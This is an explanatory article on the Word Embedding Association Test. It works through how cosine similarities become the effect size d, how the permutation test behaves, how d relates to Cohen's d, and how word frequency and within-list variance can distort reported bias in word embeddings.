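# The WEAT effect size for association bias in word embeddings, and how unequal word frequencies distort it

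## Word vectors, cosine similarity and the test's four word lists

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures associations in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that computer programs use to represent words. It compares two lists of target words, such as names common in two ethnic groups, by how much closer each lies to one list of attribute words, such as pleasant words, than to a contrasting list, such as unpleasant words. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the test in a 2016 draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, and *Science* published the final version in 2017. The test produces a single number, the effect size d, and researchers usually read a large d as strong bias in the embedding and, by extension, in the text it was trained on.

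A word's frequency in that text also affects its vector, so lists of common words and lists of rare words can score differently for reasons unrelated to meaning. This distortion can enlarge d, shrink it or reverse its sign. The argument for it depends on whether the attribute lists or the target lists are unequal in frequency.

### Counts, angles and lengths

A static word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, which is a list of numbers. It builds on an observation by linguists in the 1950s that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of "ongchoi" in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. Someone who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, as spinach is, will guess that it is a leafy green.

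The simplest way to turn a word's surroundings into numbers is to count how often every other word occurs within a few places of it. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin give, "data" occurs near "information" 3,982 times, "computer" 3,325 times and "pie" 5 times. The corresponding counts are 1,683, 1,670 and 5 for "digital", and 8, 2 and 442 for "cherry". Each word's counts form a vector, and the vectors for "digital" and "information" resemble each other more than either resembles the vector for "cherry".

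To put a number on the resemblance, take two vectors with only two entries each, u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3). Their inner product (also called the dot product) multiplies matching entries and adds the results: 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is √(9 + 16) = 5 for both. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the two norms:

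cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) = 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96

If u and v are drawn as arrows from the same point, the angle between them is about 16 degrees, and the cosine of that angle is 0.96. Cosine similarity ranges from 1 for arrows pointing in the same direction, through 0 for arrows at right angles, to −1 for arrows pointing in opposite directions.

If a word occurred ten times as often in the same contexts, its row of counts would be multiplied by ten. Multiplying v by ten gives (40, 30), which raises its norm to 50 and the inner product to 240 but leaves the cosine at 0.96. Jurafsky and Martin recommend the cosine for this reason. Frequent words have longer count vectors, the raw inner product tends to be larger for long vectors, and dividing by the norms removes the effect of length. With the three counts above, "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".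 However, the division corrects only for length, so if frequency also changes a vector's direction, the cosine is still affected.

### How SGNS and GloVe learn from co-occurrence

Raw counts have an obvious fault, which is that words like "the" occur next to nearly everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the number of times two words occur together with the number to expect if they were independent:

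PMI(w, c) = log [ #(w, c) × N / ( #(w) × #(c) ) ]

Here #(w, c) is the count of w with c as its neighbour, #(w) and #(c) are the counts of each in all pairs, and N is the total number of pairs. Suppose a small text yields 10,000 pairs, with "nurse" in 100 of them and "hospital" as the neighbour in 200. They would occur together 100 × 200 / 10,000 = 2 times by chance. If they occur together 16 times, the ratio is 8 and the PMI is 3 with logarithms to base 2, or about 2.08 with natural logarithms. One joint occurrence would give a PMI of −1 in base 2, and none would give minus infinity. Many researchers therefore use positive PMI, which replaces every negative value with zero.

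Count and PMI vectors have one entry for each word in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and most entries are zero. The embeddings in common use are much shorter, with between 50 and 1,000 entries, none of which has a clear meaning on its own. Skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, presented and which forms part of the word2vec software, arrives at them by a guessing exercise. The program starts with random vectors, two per word: one for the word itself and one for the word in its role as somebody else's neighbour, or context. It then runs through the text. On reaching "tablespoon of apricot jam" it takes "apricot" and "jam" as a real pair, and it draws k random noise words, perhaps "aardvark" and "seven", to make false pairs with "apricot". The logistic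 function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns the inner product of each pair's vectors into a probability that the pair is real. A small adjustment to the vectors then raises

log σ(w · c) + Σ log σ(−w · cᵢ)

where w is the vector of "apricot", c the context vector of "jam" and the cᵢ those of the k noise words. Real pairs move towards a higher inner product, false ones towards a lower. Mikolov and colleagues found values of k from 5 to 20 useful for small data sets and from 2 to 5 sufficient for large ones. They drew noise words in proportion to each word's frequency raised to the power 3/4, and they randomly discarded many occurrences of the commonest words. When training ends, users typically keep the word vectors and throw the context vectors away, or add the two together.

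Nothing in this procedure computes a PMI. Yet in 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that PMI is what it converges on. If the vectors have enough entries for every inner product to settle at its own best value, then

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

with natural logarithms. Real embeddings have far too few entries for that, so the equation holds only approximately, and the training objective penalises errors on frequent pairs more heavily than errors on rare ones. There is a further gap that matters for WEAT. The equation concerns a word vector and a context vector, whereas WEAT takes cosines between one word vector and another. Levy and Goldberg themselves remark that they know of no formal proof that SGNS gives similar words a high inner product, though that is the intuition behind it.

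GloVe, the other method that recurs in the literature on WEAT, begins with the counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, observed that ratios of co-occurrence probabilities separate meanings better than the probabilities themselves do. In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as probable. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratio stayed close to 1. Since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, they fitted vectors to log counts:

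wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j occurs near word i, w̃ⱼ is a context vector, and each b is a single number belonging to one word. In the fit, a pair's weight grows with its count until the count reaches 100, so rare pairs get little weight. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran their main tests on ready-made GloVe vectors from 840 billion words of web text. They repeated the tests on word2vec vectors from Google News and again found significant results and large effects.

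Contextual models such as BERT and GPT-2 compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it, so "mouse" gets one vector in a sentence about pets and another in a sentence about computers. To run WEAT on such a model, researchers must first decide how to get a single vector for each word. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, for example, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) pool the vectors that a model produces for a word in up to 20 sentences. Other researchers have built versions of the test that treat the variation between contexts as part of the measurement.

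### From reaction times to cosines

WEAT copies the design of a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998. A participant sorts words as fast as possible with two keys. In one round flowers and pleasant words share a key, and insects and unpleasant words share the other; in another round flowers go with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. People are much quicker in the first arrangement, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of which concepts are linked in the mind. (How valid and reliable the IAT is as a measure of unconscious bias remains in dispute.)

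Caliskan-Islam and colleagues put cosine similarity in the place of reaction time, on the assumption that a quick response and a small angle both indicate nearness in meaning. For their opening test they took over the word lists of the 1998 study:

| Role | Letter | List | First entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target words | X | 25 flowers | aster, clover, hyacinth |
| Target words | Y | 25 insects | ant, caterpillar, flea |
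| Attribute words | A | 25 pleasant words | caress, freedom, health |
| Attribute words | B | 25 unpleasant words | abuse, crash, filth |

The calculation finds how much closer each flower and each insect lies to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, and d expresses the gap between flowers and insects in standard deviations. On the GloVe vectors, d was 1.50. The test uses lists because single words are unreliable. The word "iris", for example, also means part of the eye, and a static embedding combines both senses in one vector. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues concede that a cosine has no intuitive meaning on its own, and they base their argument on comparisons between lists.

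The IAT study had found an effect size of 1.35 for the same words, with 32 participants. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues rule out comparing the two figures. The embedding test uses words in place of participants, so the spread used to calculate d is the spread among 25 flowers and 25 insects, and it does not measure how much people differ.

### Which words are the targets

The same kind of words can serve as targets in one WEAT test and attributes in another. Among the ten standard tests, one uses male and female names as targets and career and family words as attributes. Two others use school subjects as targets (mathematics or science against the arts) and male and female terms such as "he" and "she" as attributes. Describing a study as measuring "gender bias with WEAT" therefore does not specify whether its gender words were targets or attributes.

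Inconsistent notation makes this worse. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) describes a fairness toolkit that uses A₁ and A₂ for the social groups and W₁ and W₂ for the stereotype words, and scores the A words against the W words. Its worked example uses mathematics, arts and gender words, as the original test did, but makes the gender words the targets. This is legitimate, but it changes which words are used to compute the standard deviation, and therefore changes the effect size. Other papers call the targets category words and the attributes context words, or use X and Y for the attributes. Even the 2016 draft is inconsistent in one place, where the text describes a significance test that reshuffles the attribute words but the formula below it reshuffles the targets.

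From here on, X and Y are the target words, which the test scores, and A and B are the attribute words it scores them against, whatever letters a given paper uses. The convention matters because a proof about unequal frequencies in A and B does not necessarily hold for unequal frequencies in X and Y.

### Who uses the test now

Static embeddings are old by the standards of language models, but people still build and use them. In July 2025 the Stanford NLP Group released new GloVe vectors, the largest set trained on 220 billion words. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) explain in *A New Pair of GloVes* that the 2014 vectors were still widely used although the language had changed.

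Embeddings appeal to social scientists because one trained on texts from a particular period or place records the associations in those texts. Ono and colleagues list studies on gender stereotypes in internet English, on 200 years of stereotypes about social groups, and on dozens of languages, as well as applications to clinical notes, legal opinions and court proceedings. Variants of the test now exist for image, speech and video models. FairLangProc packages WEAT with other bias measures for programmers who work with current language models.

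WEAT is also used in audits. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six language models play recruiter and job seeker while they varied the wording of job advertisements. As recruiters, the models recommended jobs less strongly to women when the advertisement used words like "competitive". Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite WEAT effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45 as corroboration, well above the 0.8 conventionally considered large. They also propose an audit procedure for companies that must meet the European Union's rules on high-risk AI. The behavioural result doesn't depend on WEAT, but the claim that the models' word representations contain the same bias depends on the effect size, d. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know what besides bias can raise d above 1.

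## How the test turns cosine similarities into an effect size

The flowers-and-insects test reduces 2,500 cosines, one for each pairing of 50 target words with 50 attribute words, to a single effect size of 1.50. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) give the formulas for this calculation in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, in the version published in *Science*. You can do the calculation by hand if each list has only two words.

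### One score for each target word

In this example, the flowers (X) are rose and daisy, the insects (Y) are moth and wasp, the pleasant words (A) are love and peace, and the unpleasant words (B) are filth and grief. The cosines are invented.

| Target word | love | peace | filth | grief | Mean for A | Mean for B | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose (X) | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
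| daisy (X) | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| moth (Y) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| wasp (Y) | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

The last column is the association score, which the test computes separately for each target word w:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means the word lies closer, on average, to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. Of the four words, only wasp has a negative score, and moth's is slightly positive.

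### From the scores to d

The mean score is (0.10 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.08 for the flowers and (0.02 − 0.02) / 2 = 0 for the insects, so the difference in means is 0.08. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change this difference. If every score rose by 0.05, both insects would look pleasant, but the difference would still be 0.08. A positive difference therefore means that flowers are more pleasant than insects in this embedding, though insects may be pleasant too.

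A difference of 0.08 between average cosines is hard to judge on its own, so the test divides it by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words, X and Y together:

d = [ mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y ] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

The four scores have a mean of 0.04 and deviate from it by 0.06, 0.02, −0.02 and −0.06. The squared deviations sum to 0.008. Dividing this sum by 4, the number of scores, and taking the square root gives the population standard deviation, 0.0447, so d = 0.08 / 0.0447 = 1.79. Dividing by 3 instead gives the sample standard deviation, 0.0516, and d = 1.55.

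The published formula divides by "std-dev" without specifying the sample or population version, and later researchers have used both. According to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), which adapts WEAT to whole sentences, the original computer code uses the sample version. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) use the population version to analyse the test in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) seem to use the population version too, in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*. Their example has scores of 0.5, 0.3, −0.6 and −0.3 and a stated d of about 1.93. The population formula gives 1.92 for those scores, and the sample formula gives 1.66. The choice matters much less for lists of realistic length, changing d by about 3 per cent with 16 target words and 1 per cent with 50.

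### S and the permutation test

For the significance test, Caliskan and colleagues go back a step and use the scores without the division:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

In the example, S = 0.16 − 0 = 0.16. When X and Y have n words each, S is n times the difference between the means. If the lists differ in length, the two sums are not comparable, so *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), a study of WEAT across languages, modifies the statistic to account for unequal lengths.

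A permutation test compares the observed S with the values that other groupings of the same words would give. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recalculates S each time. The scores of the individual words stay as they are, and only the labels X and Y move. Four words allow six divisions:

| Words labelled X | Words labelled Y | S |
|---|---|---|
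| rose, daisy | moth, wasp | 0.16 |
| rose, moth | daisy, wasp | 0.08 |
| rose, wasp | daisy, moth | 0 |
| daisy, moth | rose, wasp | 0 |
| daisy, wasp | rose, moth | −0.08 |
| moth, wasp | rose, daisy | −0.16 |

The one-sided p-value is the share of these divisions whose S is greater than the observed one. Like the draft, the published text mistakenly describes reshuffling the attribute words, but the formula reshuffles the target words. Using d instead of S would give the same p-value, because the pooled standard deviation is the same in all six rows.

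None of the six values exceeds 0.16, so p is 0 under the published formula. But the observed grouping is one of the six, so if ties count, p is 1/6, or about 0.17, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. With so few words, the "large" effect of 1.79 is weak evidence, though a p-value of 0 makes it look strong.

The problem is worse with one word on each side. Ethayarajh and colleagues compare "door" with "curtain" using "masculine" and "feminine" as attributes, get a p-value of 0.0, and call the association highly significant. Two words allow only two groupings, however. The strict formula can return only 0 or 0.5, depending on which word has the higher score, and counting ties turns these into 0.5 and 1. The zero is an artefact of the strict inequality. (Their objection to d itself, which is always 2 or −2 in such a test, is a separate matter.)

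The order of the target lists also affects the result. If moth and wasp were X and the flowers Y, d would be −1.79 and p would be 5/6, or 1 if ties are counted. *Global Voices, Local Biases* points out that a negative d with a p-value above 0.95 indicates an association that would be significant if the two target lists were swapped.

Checking every division is impractical for longer lists. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 divisions, which a computer can check quickly, but two sets of 25 allow about 126 trillion. According to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, Caliskan and colleagues drew 100,000 divisions at random, fitted a normal curve to the resulting values of S, and read the p-value off the curve's tail. This let them report a p-value of 10⁻⁷. Since 100,000 random divisions are too few to establish so small a value by counting, the figure depends on the curve being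 accurate far beyond the sampled values.

The sentence study does not use the normal curve because its own data were not always normal. Its supplementary materials explain that when there are more than 100,000 divisions, the program samples 99,999 of them, adds one more as if it had matched the observed result, and counts ties toward the p-value. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 10⁻⁵. *Statistically significant detection of semantic shifts using contextual word embeddings* (2021), which uses permutation tests to find words whose meaning has changed, handles p-values of zero more simply by reporting them as 1/n, where n is the number of permutations.

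### The results of 2017

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words, using word lists from earlier psychological studies. The p-values in the table are theirs, rounded up. Each mean difference is the value of S from R-universe's *Replication Replication*, a page of code and output for the statistical language R, divided by the number of words in each target list. The last column gives the effect sizes for the word2vec vectors trained on Google News.

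| Targets (X / Y) | Attributes (A / B) | Words per target / attribute list | d, GloVe | p, GloVe | Mean difference, GloVe | d, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 / 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.090 | 1.54 |
| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 / 25 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.092 | 1.63 |
| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 32 / 25 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.051 | 0.58 |
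| The same groups, names from a hiring study | Pleasant / unpleasant | 16 / 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.045 | 1.24 |
| The same names as in the row above | Pleasant / unpleasant, shorter lists | 16 / 8 | 1.28 | 10⁻³ | 0.057 | 0.72 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 8 / 8 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ | 0.158 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female terms | 8 / 8 | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 8 / 8 | 1.24 | 10⁻² | 0.043 | 1.24 |
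| Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 6 / 7 | 1.38 | 10⁻² | 0.084 | 1.30 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 8 / 8 | 1.21 | 10⁻² | 0.048 | −0.08 |

(The word2vec tests on names from the hiring study used 18 names per group, because the two embeddings lack different words.)

All ten GloVe results match the direction psychologists had found in people, and all ten effect sizes exceed 1, but the mean differences are less uniform. The difference between flowers and insects is 0.090, twice the 0.045 difference between the names from the hiring study, yet both tests have a d of 1.50. The names' scores are less spread out, so the test divides their difference by a smaller standard deviation.

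The published effect sizes match those in the 2016 draft by Caliskan and colleagues, but some other details changed. The p-value for mathematics and arts changed from 10⁻² to 0.018, and the number of participants in the human study of science and arts changed from 83 to 91. A more important correction is that the draft reports large, significant effects in every word2vec test, whereas the final paper reports one exception, the test using names of young and old people (d = −0.08, p = 0.57). The final paper attributes this exception to the test's small number of target words and to those words being fairly rare in the news text.

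Even the corrected claim overstates the results. The paper says that the other nine word2vec effects are large, but its table lists 0.58 and 0.72 for two of the three race tests, both below the conventional threshold of 0.8. The first race test, which removed some rare names from the original lists, has a d of 0.58 with word2vec but 1.41 with the paper's other embedding. Ono and colleagues obtain 0.95 for the same test with a smaller GloVe model, trained on 6 billion words. A WEAT result therefore depends on the embedding as much as on the words in the lists.

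The R-universe page also shows how imprecise a sampled p-value can be. With 1,000 random divisions per test, the first six tests have a p-value of 0, meaning only that none of the 1,000 scored higher than the real lists. Two runs of the disease test give p-values of 0.004 and 0.001.

Caliskan and colleagues warn against interpreting p, as well as d, the way one would in the Implicit Association Test. In that test, a small p-value means that the result is unlikely to be an accident of which people took part, whereas in WEAT it concerns only how the words are grouped. A d of 1.41 for names, however small its p-value, doesn't measure how prejudiced the writers were or how many of them shared the association.

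### Scoring a single list

The 2017 paper also describes a variant for a single list of targets, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), which later papers call the single-category WEAT, or SC-WEAT. It has no Y to compare with X, so each word gets a standardised score of its own:

s(w, A, B) = [ mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B ] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together

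The denominator is now the sample standard deviation of one target word's cosines across the attribute words. For rose, whose cosines are 0.30, 0.26, 0.20 and 0.16, this is 0.062, so the score is 0.10 / 0.062 = 1.61.

Caliskan and colleagues used the variant to compare embeddings with official statistics. They scored 50 occupations against female and male terms, and the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. For 50 first names that both sexes use, the correlation with the share of women among people with each name was 0.84. The R-universe page, which uses name statistics from the Social Security Administration instead of the census, gives a correlation of 0.86.

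These correlations are the paper's best evidence that cosine differences track something outside the text. They support the ordering of the occupations but don't show where zero should be, because adding the same amount to every occupation's score would turn some "male" occupations "female" without changing the correlation.

### What a small p-value leaves open

The permutation test assumes exchangeability: if the null hypothesis is true, the labels X and Y are interchangeable, and the observed scores would have been equally likely under any other division of the words. A small p-value is evidence against that assumption but doesn't show why it fails. Two lists can differ in meaning, as flowers and insects do, but they can also differ in how often their words occur. If frequency affects the scores, that difference alone makes the labels non-exchangeable.

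Suppose instead that the flowers and insects in the worked example have the same associations, with true scores of 0.02 and −0.02 in each list. Suppose also that rose and daisy are common words, moth and wasp are rare ones, and being common adds 0.08 to a word's score. The flowers then score 0.10 and 0.06 and the insects 0.02 and −0.02, as before, so S is still 0.16, d is 1.79 or 1.55, and p is 0 or 1/6. It is therefore impossible to determine from the four scores alone whether the difference comes from association or word frequency.

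Longer lists don't help if they have the same imbalance. Suppose one list has eight common words, the other has eight rare ones, and the shift is big enough to give every common word a higher association score than every rare one. Of the 12,870 ways to divide the words into two lists of eight, only the actual division then produces a difference that large, so p is below 0.0001. Adding words makes the test more sensitive to any systematic difference between the lists, whatever its source.

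Unequal word frequencies in the attribute lists affect the test in a different way. The test never reshuffles A and B, so any imbalance between them is present in every division of the target words. The imbalance cancels out of S if it shifts every target word's score by the same amount, but if it shifts the flowers' and insects' scores by different amounts, it contributes to the observed difference. The p-value can't be used to separate that contribution from the effect of meaning.

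*Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) avoids the problem by treating the p-value only as a description of how easily the scores separate X from Y. A value of 0 means perfect separation in the stereotyped direction, 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation in the opposite direction. This interpretation is safe because it involves no claim about the cause of the separation.

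Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak think the problem starts earlier, with the averaging. Each target word's score is already a mean over the attribute words, so the test ignores the variation among individual cosines. To illustrate the problem, they simulated cosines for lists of eight words, drawing them all from one normal distribution so that there was no bias, and they present a sample with a d of 1.27 and a low p-value. However, they chose that sample because it was unusual, and a test at the 5 per cent level should give a false positive in about one of every twenty such samples. When all the scores come from one distribution, the labels are exchangeable, and the permutation test has its stated error rate whether or not the scores are averages. The objection is stronger when the result is generalised to other attribute words. The test keeps A and B fixed, so a small p-value does not show that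 another set of pleasant words would produce the same result.

The permutation test also treats the word vectors as fixed, although a rare word's vector is estimated from little data. In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues (2024) estimate the uncertainty in each word's GloVe vector and carry it through to d. They applied the method to three of the gender tests on a corpus of twentieth-century American English. The test for careers and family had the largest point estimate of the three. Its effect was significantly larger than the one for mathematics and arts (p < 0.001), but not significantly larger than the one for science and arts (p = 0.11). The method accounts for random error from sparse data, which reshuffling words ignores, but it does not remove systematic shifts. If frequency raises d from 0 to 1, the interval will be around 1.

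Statisticians usually handle a known nuisance factor by building it into the comparison, as two studies of other word-vector measures do. *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (2026) tests whether one word has a wider range of uses than another. Because the two words' vectors point in different average directions, the method reflects one set to match the other's average direction before shuffling the vectors. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) swaps labels only among words of equal length in one of its tests, to rule out word length as an explanation for its results.

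The same design would suit WEAT, with labels swapped only between words of similar frequency, but the two target lists must overlap in frequency. In the rebuilt example, both flowers are common and both insects are rare, so no swap is allowed. Only the observed grouping remains, so p is 1 when ties are counted.

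## What the standard deviation in the denominator does to the number

Suppose the four scores in the worked example were a hundred times smaller: 0.0010 for rose, 0.0006 for daisy, 0.0002 for moth and −0.0002 for wasp. The difference between flowers and insects would fall from 0.08 to 0.0008, too small to see if the cosines were rounded to two decimal places. The standard deviation would also fall a hundredfold, so d would still be 1.79. The p-value would not change, because S would shrink by the same factor for every regrouping of the words.

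Real vectors can behave similarly. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, ran a version of the flowers-and-insects test on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in one vector space. Pictures of flowers had an average cosine of 0.15 with the pleasant words and 0.14 with the unpleasant ones, and pictures of insects had 0.13 and 0.15. The difference in mean scores is about 0.03, a third of the 0.09 in the GloVe vectors, yet d is 1.88 for CLIP and 1.50 for GloVe. CLIP's d is larger because its scores lie closer together, which makes the denominator smaller.

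*Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves that the largest association score s a word can have depends on the attribute words. If every attribute vector is scaled to length 1, the maximum of s is the distance between the average of the A vectors and the average of the B vectors. An embedding that places male and female terms close together can therefore produce only small scores, and raw scores from two embeddings are not on the same scale. (The paper lists distances from 0.198 to 5.206 for ten language models. Two averages of unit vectors can be at most 2 apart, so the 5.206 must come from unscaled vectors, but the proof doesn't depend on it.) Dividing by the standard deviation avoids this problem by giving d the same range in every embedding, but it also removes the size of the difference from the result.

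### How d relates to Cohen's d

Psychologists usually report Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups' means by the spread within the groups. WEAT divides by the spread of all the scores together, which includes the difference between the groups. Below, D stands for Cohen's version.

Take two target lists of equal size, and let Δ be the difference between their mean scores and w² the average variance within a list. Each list's mean lies Δ/2 from the overall mean, which adds Δ²/4 to the variance. The population standard deviation of all the scores is therefore √(w² + Δ²/4), and since D = Δ/w,

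d = Δ / √(w² + Δ²/4) = D / √(1 + D²/4)

In the worked example, each score lies 0.02 from its list's mean, so w = 0.02, D = 0.08 / 0.02 = 4 and d = 4 / √5 = 1.79, as before.

| Cohen's D | WEAT's d | Correlation of score with list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 0.89 |

The last column is the correlation between a word's score and its membership of X or Y, coded as 1 and 0. It is always half of d. Since no correlation exceeds 1, d can't exceed 2, however far apart the lists are.

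Ono and colleagues describe d as analogous to Cohen's d and give the conventional thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for small, medium and large effects. *Global Voices, Local Biases* calls it Cohen's effect size. The mismatch between d and D is harmless at these thresholds. A D of 0.8 gives a d of 0.74, so requiring d to reach 0.8 is slightly stricter than requiring D to reach it. The pooled denominator always makes d smaller than D, so it can't be why WEAT results look large.

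Near the top of the scale, large differences in D become small differences in d. After adjusting for the original code's use of the sample standard deviation, D is about 2.3 for flowers and insects (d = 1.50) and over 5 for careers and family (d = 1.81). The second effect is about a fifth larger than the first when measured by d, but more than twice as large by Cohen's measure. The thresholds also come from behavioural research, where the standard deviation usually measures variation among people. Nobody has shown that a difference of 0.8 standard deviations among eight or 25 word scores corresponds to a large bias in practice.

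The ceiling itself varies a little. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) defines d with the sample standard deviation, which lowers the maximum to 1.41 for one word per list, 1.94 for eight and 1.98 for 25. By that standard the word2vec result for careers and family, 1.89, is almost as high as it could be. Unequal lists raise the ceiling: with 5 words in one list and 15 in the other, the population version can reach 2.31. (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak quote an effect size of 2.06 from the 2017 tests, which used equal lists and so could not have produced it. The published value is 1.06.)

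### One word on each side

With a single word in each target list there is no spread within the lists at all. Ethayarajh and colleagues work out the consequence in their Proposition 2. The numerator is the difference between the two scores, and the standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so d is 2 or −2 whatever the words are. (If the scores are identical, d is 0/0 and has no value.) They illustrate the point with pairs of words that ought to be neutral, including these:

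| Target words | Attribute words (A / B) | S | d | p | Reading in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door / curtain | masculine / feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0 | door more male |
| door / curtain | girlish / boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| door / curtain | woman / man | 0.071 | 2 | 0 | door more female |
| dog / cat | womanly / manly | 0.001 | 2 | 0 | dog more female |

The last row has a difference of 0.001 and the row above it a difference of 0.071, and both have the maximum effect size.

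With only two possible groupings, p is 0 when S is positive and 0.5 when it is negative, so the p-values add no information beyond the sign of S. The second row is therefore as conclusive as the first, and the two agree, because a negative S for girlish against boyish means that door is the more boyish word. Listing "boyish" first would have given d = 2 and p = 0. The first and third rows conflict, because compared with curtain, door is more masculine in the first but closer to "woman" than to "man" in the third. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on single attribute words.

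How much of this applies to lists of realistic length? The extreme result does not, because spread within the lists appears as soon as they contain two words with different scores. What remains is a weaker tendency for short lists to produce large values by accident. If the labels X and Y are assigned at random to N target words, the root mean square of d (a typical size, ignoring the sign) is exactly 2/√(N − 1), whatever the scores:

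| Words per target list | Typical size of d under random labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.15 |
| 8 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.36 |
| 32 | 0.25 |

With eight words per list, random labels typically produce an effect size of about 0.5, which is called "medium". The mathematics and arts result, 1.06, is twice that, which fits its p-value of 0.018. The 1.41 for the longest lists of names is more than five times the typical value for random labels with 32 words per list. Wolfe and colleagues require at least eight words per list, and of the original ten tests only the disease test, with six, has fewer. Proposition 2 is therefore a sound objection to one-word tests but gives little reason to doubt the published tests. Ethayarajh and colleagues also make a separate argument about attribute words of unequal frequency, and their claim that WEAT systematically overestimates bias has to depend mainly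 on that argument.

The effect size d doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, however long the word lists are. Even with 32 words per side, d can be close to 2 when the lists' mean scores differ by only 0.001, as long as the scores within each list are close enough together.

### Agreement within the lists

Schröder and colleagues prove that d reaches 2 or −2 only when all the words in X share one score and all the words in Y share another. (They add that the two scores must be opposite in sign, but their lemma holds without this condition, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change d.) Making the scores within each list more alike therefore raises d as effectively as moving the two lists further apart, so d is a poor measure of how cleanly the lists separate.

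Two invented cases with eight words per list show that d is a poor guide to how much the lists' scores overlap. In the first, one X word scores 0.20, the other seven score 0.004, and every Y word scores 0. The scores don't overlap, but the one high score inflates the standard deviation, so d is only 0.59. In the second, seven X words score 0.10 and one scores 0, while seven Y words score 0 and one scores 0.10. One word in each list scores the same as most of the other list, yet d is 1.50.

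Schröder and colleagues found a similar reversal with DistilBERT, a compact language model, when they compared stereotypically male and female job titles. A smaller set of titles separated more clearly by gender than a larger set but had a lower effect size. In GPT, the male and female titles had similar scores and d was low. Schröder and colleagues conclude that WEAT can confirm that a bias exists but shouldn't be used to measure its strength. That seems right for differences such as 1.2 versus 1.6.

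A more dramatic example from the same group contains an error. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) reports a d of 1.73 on the language model BERT for "footballer" and "bishop" against "hairdresser" and "sociologist". When the researchers replaced "sociologist" with "nurse", which had a more strongly female score, d fell to −0.09, and they attribute the fall to variance within the lists. But d always has the same sign as the difference between the means, and replacing a word in the second list with a more female one can only increase that difference, so d could not have become negative. Two lists of two words whose scores don't overlap have a d of at least 1.15. Either the calculation or the description of the words must be wrong.

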